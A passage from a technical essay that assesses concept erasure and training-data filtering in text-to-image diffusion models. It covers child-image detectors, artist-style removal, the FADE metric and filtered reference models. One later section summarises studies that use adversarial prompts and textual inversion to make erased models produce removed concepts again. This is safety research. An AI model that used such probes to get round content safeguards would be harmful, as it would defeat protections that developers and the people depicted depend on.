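| Scan of *The Starry Night*, captioned with his name | Remove | Remove | Removed |
| Mug printed with the painting, captioned "gift mug" | Remove | Remove | Missed |
| Museum visitor with a corner of the painting behind them | Remove if partial views count | Remove if partial views count | Depends on the caption |
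| Modern imitation, captioned "in the style of Van Gogh" | Keep | Remove | Removed |
| Modern imitation, captioned with the imitator's name | Keep | Remove | Missed |
| Photograph of a street named after him | Keep | Keep | Removed by mistake |

The narrower rule suits an artist who wants their own work withdrawn. But it leaves in imitations captioned "in the style of Van Gogh", which can teach the model both the style and its name. A company that wants to remove the style needs the broader rule, and someone then has to decide how much of Van Gogh's influence a painter's work can show before it is excluded too.

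Removal normally means deleting the image together with its caption. Deleting only the artist's name from the caption would leave a model that can still produce the style but doesn't link it to the artist, which is close to what critics say some erasers achieve. Deleting the pair also removes an example of whatever else the picture shows, such as a wheat field or a café at night.

### Finding the images

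Large web datasets contain billions of images, too many for most developers to label by hand, so they rely on automatic detectors. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of detecting children on two image collections. CC3M has about 2.3 million images with cleaned-up captions. LAION-Face has about 34 million images in which software found a human face, with captions taken almost unchanged from the web. Human annotators had labelled 10,000 CC3M images that contain people and 2,000 LAION-Face images. The researchers left out the 63 CC3M images and 15 LAION-Face images on which the annotators disagreed. Annotators would presumably disagree much more often about whether a painting looks like a Van Gogh.

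Some of the detectors estimate ages from faces, some answer questions about an image, and others search or interpret the caption. These are results for CC3M, where LLaVA is an openly available model that answers questions about images:

| Detector | Images of children found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption search for "child" or "children" as whole words | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Language model that reads the caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
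| LLaVA, shown the image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| LLaVA, shown the image and the caption | 89.8% | 13.0% |
| The same, plus a caption search for 556 terms | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The last step, adding the long list of terms, caught about 70 more of the 1,675 images of children but wrongly flagged about 1,800 more of the 8,262 others. The search matches parts of words, so the term "brat" flags every caption that contains "celebration".

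On LAION-Face, the best combination was Amazon's face-analysis service plus a language model reading captions, which found 92.4% of the images of children and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the others. Creţu and colleagues estimated that running it on the whole collection would take 11,920 days and cost $23,400. They therefore filtered both collections with LLaVA and the long list, which found only 87.3% of the images of children in the LAION-Face sample. They estimated that at least 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

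About 7% of CC3M's images show a child. If a collection of a billion images had the same share, a detector that misses 6.1% of them would leave

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.07 \times 0.061 \approx 4.3\ \text{million}$$

images of children in the retained data. The filter discarded 27.2% of CC3M, so it would discard about 272 million of the billion images. Only 66 million of those would show a child. The share of such images in the retained data would drop from 7% to about 0.6%.

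It is unclear whether the number (4.3 million) or the share (0.6%) matters more. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger collections, partly because more images slip through. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied the number and the share of unsafe images separately. They found that, for a fixed amount of training, the share determined how often a model generated unsafe images. They tested collections of up to 8 million images, so the result may not hold at a billion.

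A single artist's style appears in far fewer images than children do, which makes false alarms the bigger problem. Suppose 100,000 of the billion images show the style. A detector that finds 93.9% of them misses 6,100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other images, it discards about 10 million unrelated images, more than 100 for every correct removal. I know of no comparable benchmark for styles.

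Detectors also apply different definitions of the concept. Friedrich and colleagues used a classifier called LlavaGuard to label violence, nudity and other unsafe content in 7.94 million images, and it flagged 96,000 (1.2%). They then built a stricter collection by also removing any image flagged by at least one of three other classifiers. This removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, though a majority of the three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of them. Each collection contains 0% unsafe images only as measured by the classifiers used to filter it.

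### Parts that filtering does not reach

Even a perfect filter only affects the parts of the model that train on the filtered data. Training all three parts of a model like Stable Diffusion from scratch is expensive, so developers usually train only the denoising network and take the text encoder and the autoencoder, frozen, from an existing model. Creţu and colleagues did the same, using the CLIP text encoder and the autoencoder that Stable Diffusion uses, neither of which had trained on their filtered data.

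The text encoder is the more worrying of the two. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it probably places "Van Gogh" near descriptions of pictures that look like his. A denoising network that never trained on his paintings still receives that embedding when a user types his name. If the network has learned to draw other Post-Impressionist paintings from captions with similar embeddings, the name may be enough to produce something close to his style. Fuchi and Takagi's eraser shows how much the encoder can matter, because it removes a concept by changing only that part, which a filtered model with a frozen encoder leaves unaltered.

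The autoencoder probably matters less. It can compress and restore a Van Gogh painting, including the brushstrokes, but during image generation it only decodes the latent that the denoising network produces and doesn't receive the prompt.

Friedrich and colleagues trained denoising networks on the same filtered data with different frozen encoders. The model with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content, generated unsafe images less often than the model with ordinary CLIP. The choice of frozen encoder therefore affects what a filtered model generates. But SafeCLIP may have this effect because it steers unsafe prompts towards harmless images, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary CLIP supplies knowledge that the filter removed.

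Leakage could also have come from other parts of their training process. They trained the denoising network partly to agree with pretrained image-recognition networks, which had learned from other data. Their main dataset consisted of images generated by FLUX and Midjourney. These generators may have learned from unsafe images, and their safe-looking outputs could carry traces of that training, although nobody has shown that this happens here. In a separate run, the researchers trained on real web images instead, and the model still generated unsafe content.

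### References built by fine-tuning

Training small models from scratch takes relatively little compute. Creţu and colleagues trained each CC3M model on four GPUs for five days, about 480 GPU-hours, compared with tens of thousands for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. They gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same starting weights, hyperparameters, random noise and data order, so differences between the two models mostly reflect the filtering. With the same prompt and seed, the models often drew people in similar clothes and poses against similar backgrounds, and the main visible change was that the people looked older.

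Such small models are less useful for studying artists' styles. A collection of 2.3 million images may contain too few works by any one painter for even the unfiltered model to learn the style, leaving nothing to erase. Researchers who work on styles therefore tend to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on UnlearnCanvas, whose pictures each show a single object and have captions like "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style".

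George and colleagues used this approach to measure how closely TILDE, their tilting method, and other erasers match a filtered model. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all of UnlearnCanvas to get an original model. For each of Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, they then fine-tuned a fresh copy of version 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas without that style. Cho and colleagues had done something similar, but their references left out all three styles at once, so when they tested the erasure of Monet, the reference also lacked the benchmark's Picasso and Van Gogh pictures, which the original model had trained on.

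George and colleagues present their references as models that have never seen the target style. That is true of the fine-tuning data, but it is very unlikely to be true of the starting weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from training on LAION's billions of web images, which nobody had filtered for Van Gogh, Picasso or Monet. The paper's main experiments use version 1.5 as the base model and include erasing Van Gogh's and Monet's styles, which makes sense only if the model can already paint in them. (The appendix says that erasure starts from the copy fine-tuned on all of UnlearnCanvas, so it is not entirely clear which model the erasers edited.)

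The benchmark's version of a style also differs from the real one. George and colleagues observed that its "Van Gogh" images have different colours, brushwork and composition from his paintings, and that the benchmark's own classifier does poorly on images in his actual style. Their Van Gogh reference is therefore filtered for UnlearnCanvas's pictures, but not for Van Gogh. It is a sound reference for undoing the effect of those pictures on a model fine-tuned on them, but a poor one for determining what a model without any knowledge of Van Gogh would do.

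Cho and colleagues' references also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For Van Gogh prompts, they produced browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. These look like errors but may partly reflect his real style, retained from the earlier training, since blue, swirling backgrounds are characteristic of his best-known paintings. The references' consistency is also less impressive than it seems, because the three models had different fine-tuning seeds but shared all of their earlier training. The distance between them probably understates how far apart three models trained from scratch would be.

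If the references do retain the style, measuring closeness to them could reward incomplete erasure. An eraser that removed every trace of Van Gogh, including what version 1.5 had learned from the web, could end up further from the reference than one that left those traces in place. The references would probably also relearn the style faster than a model with no knowledge of it, making them too easy a standard for erased models to meet in fine-tuning tests.

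Creţu and colleagues avoided contaminated starting weights by choosing a concept newer than the model. They treated Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a perfectly filtered model for Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after the model had finished training. None of the model's parts could have trained on pictures of Sprigatito, and the researchers couldn't get the model to draw it by prompting. The name still hints at the character's appearance, since "gatito" is Spanish for a small cat, so they repeated their fine-tuning test with the letters shuffled. This method doesn't require training a new filtered model, but it can't supply a reference for Van Gogh or anything else that was already on the web.

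### What filtering removes besides the target

Creţu and colleagues also tested concepts that often appear alongside children. They prompted their models for "playground", "mother" and "woman", generated 50 images for each, and asked people to rate from −3 to 3 how confident they were that an image showed the prompted concept.

On LAION-Face, filtering lowered the raters' confidence in playgrounds by 2.28 points. On CC3M, the change was small and not statistically significant. This is probably because LAION-Face contains only images with faces, and the people in playgrounds are mostly children, so removing children removed most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's images contain no people, which probably left enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

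The effects on adult women were subtler. Filtering did not make either model worse at generating a mother or a woman, but raters judged the women in "mother" images to be 12.5 years older after filtering on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face. The ages of the women in "woman" images did not change significantly, but on LAION-Face these images had roughly twice the odds of looking like a painting or other stylised picture rather than a photograph.

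Some of this damage came from false alarms, because the filter also discarded many images without children. Creţu and colleagues trained another model on each collection after filtering the images more precisely. On LAION-Face, the new filter wrongly flagged 7.8% of images without children, down from 18.1%, and found almost as many children. Mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised, but playgrounds remained much harder to generate. On CC3M, switching to the more precise filter made playgrounds significantly harder to generate and mothers more stylised. The researchers concluded that both filters have side effects. Since they trained only one model per filter on each collection, chance differences between training runs may explain some of the mixed results.

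By contrast, Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality. Their filtered model had an FID of 28.1 on COCO captions, against 27.9 for the model trained on everything, and a CLIP score of 0.261 against 0.260. But they had removed only 1.2% of the images, while Creţu and colleagues had removed more than a quarter. Even so, Creţu and colleagues' overall scores showed little of the damage. They compared their models on four sets of captioned images with CMMD, which serves the same purpose as FID. Only two of the eight comparisons showed a significant change, both on CC3M, and neither involved the LAION-Face model that did poorly on playgrounds.

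There is less evidence about styles. When Cho and colleagues tested styles other than the target, a classifier recognised the requested style in 98% of the original model's images and 93% of the reference's. Much of that drop may come from leaving three styles out of the reference's training at once. If the 49 other styles in each test included the other two missing styles, those two would account for about four of the five percentage points.

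When the filtered model is the standard, the source of a side effect matters. Removing pictures of children also removes some playgrounds, which is a real consequence of training without those pictures. If the filter also drops pictures because their captions mention a celebration, that is a mistake, but a comparison with the filtered model treats both losses as correct. An eraser that kept celebrations intact would therefore score worse than one that happened to damage them in the same way as the filter.

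## How close erased models come to filtered models in what they generate

To measure how far an erased model's output lies from a filtered model's, Cho and colleagues use FADE, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For a prompt $y$, let $p_f(x \mid y)$ be the probability that the filtered model gives to an image $x$, and $p_e(x \mid y)$ the probability that the erased model gives to it. Written out, the score is

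$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_f}\left[\log \frac{p_f(x \mid y)}{p_e(x \mid y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_e}\left[\log \frac{p_e(x \mid y)}{p_f(x \mid y)}\right]$$

The left-hand average uses images from the filtered model, and the right-hand average uses images from the erased model. Each average is large when the other model would almost never generate those images.

Suppose that a request for a Van Gogh can produce only two kinds of picture, paintings with wavy backgrounds and plain pictures in no particular style. The filtered model paints 90% of the time and the erased model 20% of the time. The two averages are

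$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 1.36$$

so FADE is about 2.51. If the erased model painted only once in 10,000 pictures, the score would be 10.3, and 8.0 of that would come from the filtered model's images. The score has no upper limit.

The same study's language-model experiments show more clearly what FADE detects. One question in the TOFU benchmark asks for the profession of an invented author's father. Three filtered models, which had never trained on the answer, each gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a probability between 15% and 41%. After the mildest of five unlearning methods, the model gave that answer a probability of about one in a billion, and one of its most likely answers was that its understanding didn't cover the subject. After gradient ascent, the model only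 repeated the word "narratives". A model that had never learned the fact would not give either response.

### Estimating the score for a diffusion model

A language model assigns a probability to every answer, but the exact probability of an image under a diffusion model is too expensive to compute. Cho and colleagues estimate the log-ratio from how well each network removes noise:

1. Generate images from the filtered model for the prompt.
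2. Mix noise into each image at 100 evenly spaced time steps.
3. Have both networks guess the noise in the same noisy images.
4. At each step, subtract the filtered network's squared error from the erased network's, multiply by a weight $\gamma_t$, and add up the results.
5. Repeat with images from the erased model, with the networks' roles swapped, and add the two totals.

In symbols, with $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_e$ for the filtered and erased networks, steps 1 to 4 compute

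$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_f}\left[\log \frac{p_f(x \mid y)}{p_e(x \mid y)}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_t \left(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_e(z_t, y, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_f(z_t, y, t)\|^2\right)\right]$$

The justification is that a diffusion model's denoising errors put an upper bound on the negative log-probability of an image. The bound is a sum over time steps, and most terms are a weighted squared error plus a constant that is the same for both models, so the constants cancel when one model's bound is subtracted from the other's.

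The weights are very uneven. With $\alpha_t$ as before, falling from nearly 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise, the paper's formula simplifies to

$$\gamma_t = \frac{\alpha_{t-1} - \alpha_t}{2\,\alpha_t\,(1 - \alpha_{t-1})}$$

A step from 0.99 to 0.98 has a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.02 for a step from 0.50 to 0.49. FADE therefore gives most weight to differences in fine detail, which the model determines late in generation, and much less to differences in layout.

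The estimate assumes that the gap between the bound and the true value is about the same for both models. Cho and colleagues argue that this holds because the models have the same architecture and mostly the same training data. The assumption seems reasonable for two filtered models, but it is less likely to hold for an erased model, because an eraser such as ESD trains the network to give wrong predictions for the target concept.

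Errors in the estimate can also make one of the two averages negative, which is impossible for the true value. Cho and colleagues take the absolute value of each average so that the two can't cancel each other out. But an estimate of −5 then counts as 5, and readers can't tell from the final score that the approximation failed.

### Results on artists' styles

Cho and colleagues tested four erasers on UnlearnCanvas, with Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh as targets and fine-tuned reference models that lacked all three styles. The erasers were ESD, EDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn, which changes only the weights that most influence the target. The prompts named the erased style. The researchers also compared filtered models that differed only in their random seed.

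| Model compared with the filtered model | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh | Van Gogh prompts: images not classified as Van Gogh | Van Gogh erased: other styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model with another seed | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 | 99% | 93% |
| Original model | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 | 0% | 98% |
| Scissorhands | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 | 88% | 51% |
| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 | 100% | 72% |
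| SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 | 26% | 94% |
| EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 | 98% | 66% |

The table supports Cho and colleagues' argument that a classifier can miss a large difference between an erased model and the filtered model. EDiff and the filtered model have almost equal classifier counts, yet EDiff's FADE is about 170 times the distance between two filtered models.

Surprisingly, the original model was closer to the filtered model by FADE than any of the erased models were, even though it drew a recognisable Van Gogh every time. A developer who relied on FADE alone would therefore choose the original model over the erased ones.

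One explanation is that a wrong style resembles the right style more than it resembles no style. The filtered models produced some kind of painting for every name, such as a mixture of red and blue watercolours for Monet, while ESD and EDiff mostly produced neutral pictures. In the two-outcome example, an original model that produces a painting 99% of the time scores only 0.22 against the filtered model, even if all of its paintings are Van Goghs, because the example doesn't distinguish between kinds of painting. The real score does, but a network that produces one painter's brushstrokes will probably also remove noise from another's fairly well.

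Another explanation is that erasure damaged the models in general. The FID on the benchmark was 49.0 for the original model and 49.8 for the filtered one, but between 59.0 and 109.3 for the erased models. If an eraser makes the network worse at denoising everything, its FADE rises for reasons unrelated to Van Gogh. Running FADE on prompts for the other styles would help separate the two explanations. Cho and colleagues suggest this test, but their image results don't include it.

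FADE measures only how much the outputs of the erased and filtered models differ, so it can't detect unwanted knowledge that the erased model retains. Cho and colleagues nonetheless introduce it as a remedy for tests that pass models "retaining unwanted knowledge".

A difference between what erased and filtered models generate can itself do harm. Cho and colleagues point out that if a model draws in many styles but returns neutral pictures for one artist, anyone can tell that its developer erased that artist. They compare this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. This matters when the request for erasure is private, but much less when a painter only wants the imitations to stop.

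### Low scores for models that still draw the style

George and colleagues used FADE to compare TILDE, their tilting method, with ten other erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also measured forgetting accuracy, the share of images for target prompts in which a vision-language model, when asked, did not find the target. They asked the same kind of question about related styles and about general subjects, where a high score means that the erased model can still draw them. Here are the results for eight of the erasers on styles:

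| Eraser | FADE | Forgetting accuracy | Related styles kept | General subjects kept | FID from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 130 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 9.6 |
| UCE | 138 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 14.8 |
| Scissorhands | 150 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 171.3 |
| Concept ablation | 152 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 7.3 |
| ESD-x | 200 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 9.5 |
| ESD-u | 254 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 10.0 |
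| EDiff | 287 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 6.8 |
| MACE | 67,370 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 181.1 |

UCE has the second-lowest FADE, but its images still showed the target style 71% of the time. The FADE figures average Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, while the forgetting figures average Van Gogh, Monet and cartoon style. This difference doesn't explain the result, because UCE still produced both of the styles that the averages share. Its forgetting accuracy was 0.49 for Van Gogh and 0.24 for cartoons, which implies about 0.14 for Monet.

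More likely, UCE scores well because it changes the model very little, and Cho and colleagues found that the original model is already fairly close to the filtered one. UCE's good score would then mostly reflect abilities it left intact, including the ability to generate the target concept.

George and colleagues don't state which prompts they used to compute FADE, whereas Cho and colleagues used prompts that name the target. If George and colleagues used prompts for other styles, FADE measured how well each eraser preserved the rest of the model, and we would expect UCE to do well. But their scores for Scissorhands, ESD-x and EDiff (150, 200 and 287) are in the same order as Cho and colleagues' averages for Scissorhands, ESD and EDiff (169, 189 and 335) and not far from them, which suggests that they also used target prompts. In either case, a low FADE is not evidence of forgetting.

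The table also has no row for the original model or for a second filtered model. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the original averaged 93 over the three styles. If it scored about the same against George and colleagues' references, TILDE's 130, the best score among the erasers, would still be worse than no erasure. TILDE's lead over UCE is small, and there is no estimate of how much either score varies between runs. The more useful comparison is with concept ablation, which forgot the styles about as well as TILDE and scored 152.

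FADE scores for badly damaged models are hard to interpret. MACE and Scissorhands both produced images far from the original model's, with FIDs of 181.1 and 171.3, but their FADE scores were 67,370 and 150. MACE's perfect forgetting accuracy means little because the edited model could draw only 1% of ordinary subjects. Its FADE score may also reflect a failed run, since MACE kept 85% of general subjects when it erased Pikachu in the same study. FADE has no upper limit, so one broken model among the three styles would be enough to make the average that large.

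### Small models and full retraining

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by working with models small enough to retrain. Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, removed single classes from diffusion models that generate images without prompts, including one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They call retraining the best method when the retained data are available, but they considered that it required too much computation even for these models, so they instead fine-tuned the original model for one pass through the retained data.

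Panda and colleagues generated 5,000 images from each model and used a classifier to count how many showed the removed class. Their stand-in for a model trained without the class produced 93% fewer ships and 88% fewer automobiles. The reductions were 72% and 61% for their own eraser, VDU, 55% and 12% for SalUn, and 58% and 9% for ESD. The comparison puts SalUn and ESD at a disadvantage, because Panda and colleagues assumed that erasers would have no access to the retained data and removed the parts of those methods that use it. The stand-in is also a weak reference because it starts from weights that had learned to draw ships. A model trained from scratch without ships would presumably draw hardly any.

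Panda and colleagues also measured FID between each model's images and the retained data, the real images from the remaining classes, which requires no retraining. After the removal of ships, FID was 10.7 for the stand-in, 24.5 for VDU and 75.5 for SalUn. A filtered model without prompts is trained to reproduce the retained data, so distance from those data is a reasonable substitute for distance from the filtered model. This substitute doesn't work for a text-to-image model prompted for a Van Gogh, because the retained data contain no images with that caption and the filtered model's output depends on how it generalises.

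Luo and colleagues used a problem small enough that they could retrain the model for every possible deletion request. Their training set pairs every colour with every shape exactly once, and a tiny network learns a probability for each pair. The correct result of each deletion is known in advance. For example, after deleting the red circle, the model should never produce red circles, and all other pairs should stay equally likely. A method passes on a request if a test recognises the deletion at least 90% of the time and mistakes the deletion of any other pair for it at most 5% of the time.

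Retraining passed on every request. The best approximate method passed on an average of 98% of requests with 16 pairs, 29% with 64 and 17% with 256. Gradient ascent nearly eliminated the requested pair, but it distorted the probabilities of the others so much that the test raised false alarms every time, and it passed on none. When the researchers varied the amount of training, five of 28 settings passed on all 256 requests, but each took 800 updates, as many as retraining. The study did not use images, and a network this small may behave differently from Stable Diffusion, but it does show that approximate methods can fail against a reference that is not in doubt.

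### How much loss on neighbouring concepts to expect

In the same experiment, the damage was concentrated on pairs similar to the deleted one. Only 30 of the 255 other pairs share its colour or shape, but for two of the methods those 30 accounted for more than three-quarters of the false alarms. Because the correct answer was known, every change in the balance among the remaining pairs counted as an error. For artists' styles, finding the correct answer requires training a filtered model.

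Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased 15 artists, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked for work in the style of similar artists. CLIP recognised the requested similar artist in 69.0% of the original model's images, compared with 61.0% after erasure with UCE, 49.2% with MACE, 40.3% with ESD, 27.4% with AdvUnlearn and 22.8% with Receler. AdvUnlearn and Receler train against adversarial prompts. For example, models with Hieronymus Bosch erased struggled with Altdorfer's style.

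Amara and colleagues count the whole drop as unintended damage because they compare only with the original model. A model trained without Bosch might also be worse at imitating Altdorfer, so the drops of 8 to 46 points are best read as upper limits on the damage the erasers caused, assuming a filtered model would be no better at Altdorfer than the original.

The UnlearnCanvas experiment allows a rough correction. After ESD erased Van Gogh, the model drew the other styles recognisably 72% of the time, 26 points below the original model and 21 below the filtered one. At most five points of that drop from the original are therefore a normal result of never having trained on the style. SalUn scored 94%, slightly above the filtered model, but it barely erased Van Gogh.

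This correction averages over all the other styles, most of which look nothing like Van Gogh's, so filtering could cause a loss much larger than five points in the styles closest to his. George and colleagues measured this kind of loss in erased models, for example by testing Impressionism after erasing Van Gogh. They also had a filtered model for each of three painters, but their results don't include the same test on those models, which would have shown how much loss is normal.

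### When filtering barely changes the model

A filtered model is useful as a reference only if it differs measurably from the original. On UnlearnCanvas, the original model's FADE was 56 to 313 times the distance between two filtered models, which leaves plenty of room to tell a good eraser from a bad one. But each style makes up a fiftieth of that benchmark, and all the models started from the same weights. A little-known painter might have a few hundred pictures among billions on the web. Removing them might change a model trained from scratch less than changing the random seed does. An eraser that did nothing would then match the reference as well as another filtered model would.

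Luo and colleagues retrained 502 models, and the deletions they missed show how this happens with single images, in their case photographs of pets and aircraft. For one photograph, the retrained model lay about five standard deviations from the models trained with it, but in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's predictions.

A measurement can miss a deletion that is visible in the outputs. In the colour and shape task, a test that counted colours and shapes separately identified none of the deletions in the retrained models, while a test that counted colour-shape pairs in the same samples identified all of them. The separate counts failed because deleting the red circle lowers the count of red things exactly as much as deleting the red triangle does. Image benchmarks that score styles and objects separately could likewise miss the loss of a single combination, such as dogs in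 Van Gogh's style.

Partial deletion is even harder to detect, and it matters more for concepts, which consist of many images. Luo and colleagues took pairs of records and looked for the linear score that best separated the deletion of both records from other deletions. When the other deletions involved only unrelated records, the score's response to them could be as low as 14% of its response to the full deletion. When they included deletions that removed only one of the two records, the lowest achievable figure was 43%. A test that easily distinguishes a model trained without any Van Goghs from one trained on all of them may therefore be much worse at recognising a model trained on half of them.

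## Erased and filtered models under adversarial prompts and probes

A prompt that names the target concept is the easiest test of an erased model. Researchers can also search for unusual inputs that still produce the concept, or give the model part of a picture to complete. If the concept appears, they usually conclude that the erased model kept it. But the same test might also produce the concept in a model that never trained on it, so the conclusion needs such a model as a control.

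Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran one of the few controls that test whether a probe can produce a concept the model never learned. Their probe was textual inversion, which uses a few example images to find an embedding for an artificial word that makes the model draw something similar, without changing the model's weights. They trained two small diffusion models on MNIST handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and the other on every digit except zero. Textual inversion produced worse zeros from the model trained without them.

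A similar check on Stable Diffusion 1.4 used four film characters. LAION-5B contains many duplicate pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, and textual inversion worked well for both. It worked significantly worse for Gwen Stacy, who appears in few of the dataset's pictures, and for Spiderman 2099, whose film came out after the dataset was released.

Both checks support the probe only weakly. The researchers published sample images without success rates, so readers can't tell how much worse the results were. They also didn't run the probe on the full digit model after erasing zero from it. No published study seems to have run the same adversarial tests on erased and filtered versions of the same text-to-image model, so most of the evidence concerns one kind of model or the other.

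### Stable Diffusion 2.0 beside erased versions of 1.4

In the best-known full-scale comparison, by Gandikota and colleagues in 2023, Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced about three times as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4 did after erasure with ESD. The paper's abstract claimed only that ESD performed on par with "censored training".

The two models also differ in their text encoders. Version 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder, while version 2.0 uses OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION images. The same suggestive prompt therefore reaches the two denoising networks as different embeddings. Version 2.0's lower count than the unedited version 1.4 could come partly from the encoder rather than entirely from the filtering.

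The comparison also provides little evidence about adversarial prompts. Nobody had optimised the I2P prompts to defeat either model, so a model with a low count on them could still have a high count on prompts optimised against it.

### Filtered models under unsafe prompts

Friedrich and colleagues avoided the encoder problem by training one architecture, with the same frozen encoder, on datasets that differed in their share of unsafe images. They kept the natural share of 1.2% in one dataset, removed every flagged image to get 0%, and repeated unsafe images to reach 5% and 9.6%. They generated one image per prompt with each model, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts they call adversarial, which covered nine categories such as nudity, violence and self-harm. They then classified the outputs with LlavaGuard, which they had also used to label the training images.

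| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

The models were indistinguishable on harmless prompts, so testing only those prompts would show no benefit from filtering. On adversarial prompts, removing the unsafe images from the natural collection reduced unsafe outputs from 22.8% to 18.3%.

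The effect levels off quickly. Friedrich and colleagues summarised it with a curve for the percentage of unsafe outputs, $q$, as a function of the percentage of unsafe training images, $p$:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

The fraction equals one half at $p = 1.2$ and approaches 1 as $p$ grows. The curve implies that the natural share of unsafe images already does half the maximum damage, and that this maximum is about 27%.

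A filter that misses some unsafe images can lose much of its benefit. In a separate run, the researchers left half of the natural unsafe images in the training data, a share of 0.6%. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, that model gave 18.4% unsafe outputs, compared with 15.6% for the fully filtered model and 20.0% for the unfiltered one. Removing half of the images therefore eliminated only a little over a third of their effect. This estimate is rough, because it rests on one training run and each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

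Filtering the training data reduced some kinds of unsafe output more than others. Images judged to show nudity fell from 4.5% of outputs for the model trained on the natural collection to 2.7% for the model trained on the filtered one, a 40% reduction. Weapons made up a larger share of the unsafe training images (37.5%, against 27.9% for nudity), but removing them reduced weapon images only from 3.7% to 2.9%. Images judged hateful became slightly more common, rising from 0.45% to 0.57%. The researchers suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas hate and humiliation depend more on how a scene combines ordinary things.

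### The unsafe outputs that remain

A model trained on no flagged images still gave unsafe outputs for 18.3% of the adversarial prompts. To test whether the filter had missed some images, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, and the overall rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Some of that drop could have come from having fewer images, so they also trained two models on 769,000 images each. The rate was 13.8% with the strict filter and 15.3% with the ordinary one. Stricter filtering thus helped a little, but most of the unsafe outputs remained.

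The remainder persisted when the researchers replaced the synthetic training images with 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web. The model trained on them scored 23.1%. It has no unfiltered counterpart, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps on real photographs. The researchers attribute the remainder mainly to the denoising network's ability to compose unsafe scenes from safe parts.

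Part of the remainder may be false positives from LlavaGuard, the judge. A quarter of the way through training, the fully filtered model scored 33.5%, about twice its final rate. The partly trained model is unlikely to have learned more about unsafe content than the finished one, so LlavaGuard was presumably reacting to malformed images. The researchers saw this in another experiment, where visual artefacts from a damaged model triggered the classifier. The finished models' images for harmless prompts rarely triggered it, so false positives probably explain only part of the 18.3%.

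The measured rate also depends on the classifier. Four classifiers gave unsafe rates of 16.6%, 9.2%, 19.3% and 9.2% for the same outputs of the filtered model. Under all four, the fully filtered model was safer than the models trained on data with 1.2% and 5% unsafe images, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Random variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. Friedrich and colleagues trained the fully filtered model with five random seeds and found that its average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, a wider gap than that between the ordinary and strict filters. The published grid of results has the same five numbers in its first row and first column, for both the filtered and the unfiltered model, which appears to be a copying error. In a later experiment, two seeds agreed almost exactly, at 15.6%. Even so, a single filtered model is an unreliable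 reference for the exact rate that an erased model should match.

### What the text encoder contributes

The same study shows that comparing models with different text encoders can be misleading. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the filtered and unfiltered models with three frozen encoders. T5-Gemma is a general language model and was their default, CLIP is the usual choice in Stable Diffusion, and SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content.

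| Frozen text encoder | Unsafe outputs after filtering | Unsafe outputs without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

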